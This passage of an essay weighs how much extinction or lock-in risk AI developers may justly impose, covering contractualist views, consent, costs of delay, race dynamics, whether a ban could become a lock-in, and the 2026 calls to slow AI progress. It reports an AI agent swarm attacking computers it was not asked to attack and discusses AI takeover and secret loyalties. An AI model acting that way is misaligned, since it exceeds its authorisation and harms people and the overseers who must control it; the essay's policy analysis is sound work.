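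For extinction, the two views differ less than they do for vaccines. If 8 billion people each faced an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of death, about 800,000 would almost certainly die, and an ex post contractualist would give their objections full weight. If everyone instead shared a single 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, probably nobody would die, so an ex post contractualist would discount the objections. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases. As Jones notes, many people instinctively object more to the extinction risk, and they would accept less of it than his calculations allow.

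A lock-in would affect people less equally. A regime might reward its supporters and persecute a religious minority whose members could already see that they were at greater risk. On either contractualist view, benefits to everyone else couldn't simply cancel their objection. A developer would first have to justify the risk to the people with the worst prospects.

Doubt about permanence would barely weaken these objections, because contractualists don't add up objections across generations. If life under a regime would be half as good as a free life, each person would lose about half as much as from extinction. Adjusting the ceiling for the loss to one person would make it about 1 in 5,000, even if the regime were sure to fall after a hundred years.

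### Consent, fair exchange and people not yet born

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he notes that an absolute right would make ordinary life impossible, because driving a car or heating a house puts other people at some risk. He proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits them. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gains from being allowed to drive.

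AI developers would find it hard to meet this condition. A farmer in Kenya faces the same risk of extinction as a company's shareholders, but she will probably gain less if the technology succeeds, and she imposes no similar risk on them in return. Developers could make this exchange fairer by sharing profits, medicines and control. Otherwise, the people who choose the risk may accept too much of it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a risk of a few percent can be reasonable for humanity, but it is rational for selfish decision-makers who want to survive to accept more. Safer methods may not reduce the total risk, because they could encourage such people to deploy AGI sooner.

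People born under a lock-in could not have consented to the risk that produced it. Their later approval would not show that imposing the risk was acceptable, since a regime that could design its citizens could make them approve of almost anything. Compensating them would also be difficult. A developer might leave money for future victims, but the regime could confiscate it. The benefits of AI in a free future would go to different people, so they could not compensate those who suffered under a lock-in.

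Eventual escape helps only people who live to see it and those born afterwards. The non-identity problem makes it hard to say that a lock-in harmed the people born under it, because they would not have existed without it. The contractualist Rahul Kumar responds that people can owe duties to whoever comes to occupy a certain position, such as a future child, without knowing who that will be. On this view, a developer could still wrong the citizens of a future tyranny.

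Requiring future people's consent can't settle what developers should do, however, because future people can't consent to a ban on AI either. If AI would have cured cancer, people who die of cancer after a ban could also complain that nobody asked them.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom says about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would save, on average, 800,000 people now alive, fewer than die in five days. If each day of delay really resulted in 170,000 deaths and only existing people counted, it would be wrong to wait even a week to remove that risk.

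The calculation assumes that deaths would stop as soon as AI succeeded. People would still have to test treatments, manufacture them and deliver them to billions of patients, though a superintelligence might speed this up. The calculation also leaves out future generations. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of permanent lock-in by only a few billionths.

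The comparison with surgery is also weak because patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, while an AI developer would be deciding for everyone. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's calculation, people his age should generally want a faster launch than younger people do. Others his age may want to take the gamble, but they can't consent on his behalf.

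The harm caused by delay is still a good reason to keep any pause short and use it well. It is also a strong reason to continue with medical AI that can't run an army or design its own successors.

### The argument from rivals

Developers often argue that if they stop, someone worse will build the technology. Suppose a careful developer would create a 2% chance of lock-in and its rival a 6% chance. If the developer stopped, the rival would have an even chance of building the technology, so the risk would be 3%. Carrying on would therefore reduce the total risk from 3% to 2%, although the developer's own contribution would be 48 times the 1 in 2,400 ceiling. This is a strong argument for anyone who judges actions only by their results.

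But if the developer had to cut corners to stay ahead, and this raised its own risk to 4%, it would do better to stop. Its rival could be making the same argument. Each might then speed up because of the other and take risks it would not have taken alone.

An agreement could prevent this if each side could trust the other. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want to slow an extremely rapid AI transition, because they have a lot to lose from upheaval. Each country would probably discover quickly if the other began to accelerate, so neither could gain much by cheating. If the United States offered to share the benefits, it would give up the chance of getting everything, but a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord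 also says that the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as systems improve.

Some evidence points the other way. Laws to slow software improvements would be hard to enforce, as Forethought acknowledges, and a country that broke an agreement might quickly overtake its competitor. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more worried about catastrophe, but restricting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

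The argument also assumes that victory by the better side would prevent a bad lock-in. Forethought warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour, and that plans for a single country to win the race increase this danger. A democratic government would therefore need to show how it would limit its own power after winning, as well as why its rival would be worse.

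### Whether a ban could become a lock-in

A worldwide ban on advanced AI might need a powerful body to enforce it, which Bostrom warns could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding it should, because each generation of officials might find reasons to wait longer. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson makes a related objection to MacAskill's proposal that humanity reflect for a long period before making irreversible choices. He argues that any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations for centuries could also lock in its own values.

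However, the enforcers of a ban on advanced AI would lack the technology that makes an unusually durable regime plausible. They would have to rely on human inspectors, police and soldiers, who grow old and can disagree or disobey. If the enforcing body became tyrannical, the outcome would be terrible but probably not permanent. History would be a reasonable guide to how long it would last, and the average empire lasted between 200 and 300 years.

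The reply is much weaker if the enforcers keep advanced AI for themselves. Bostrom notes that a pause might exempt national security, which would move AI development into the military and make a coup easier. To avoid this, a ban would have to cover governments as well as companies. Inspectors could also concentrate on chip factories and large data centres. That would require far less surveillance than monitoring everyone with a computer, at least until powerful AI could run on ordinary machines.

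Shorter pauses carry less of this risk. One developer could use its lead to do extra safety work and resume when a competitor caught up. This would need no new authority, but the pause might be brief, since Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are only a few months apart. A longer agreement could be set to expire unless its members renewed it. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

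### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

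He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to improve alignment. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

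On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced developers. Under this law, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of systems that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

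The proposal leaves open how much risk is acceptable. It would stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI notes that it gives no values for those levels. A regulator that adopted the 1 in 2,400 ceiling would find it very hard to enforce. To be 95% confident that a failure rate was below 1 in 2,400, testers would need about 7,200 independent trials without a failure. Handing an army to AI can't be tested that many times, so the regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence or refuse permission.

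Amodei rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers can reduce the risk by building carefully. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If so, Amodei's main objection is the danger from rivals, and a treaty that both sides could verify might answer it. Otherwise, he needs a much stronger case that the remaining risk is small enough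 to impose on everyone.

Other critics object to the industry's part in setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company would therefore profit from rules that slowed its competitors, even if Amodei's concern was sincere. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, and argues that society must have a say in how people use AI. Mandatory rules would come closer than a company's promises to Hansson's idea of a fair system, but an American law would still leave most of the people at risk without a vote.

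Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would remove far more of the risk if every country complied, but it would also give up the benefits indefinitely. Either approach would be hard to verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express argues that a limit on AI self-improvement would be just as hard to check from outside, since a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions.

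Slower progress might reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than the risk of lock-in by people. Better alignment makes AI systems less likely to seize power, but it also makes them more reliable tools for a dictator. To reduce both risks, governments would have to use the extra time to limit what any one person or group could order AI systems to do. Forethought suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single company or official could control it all.
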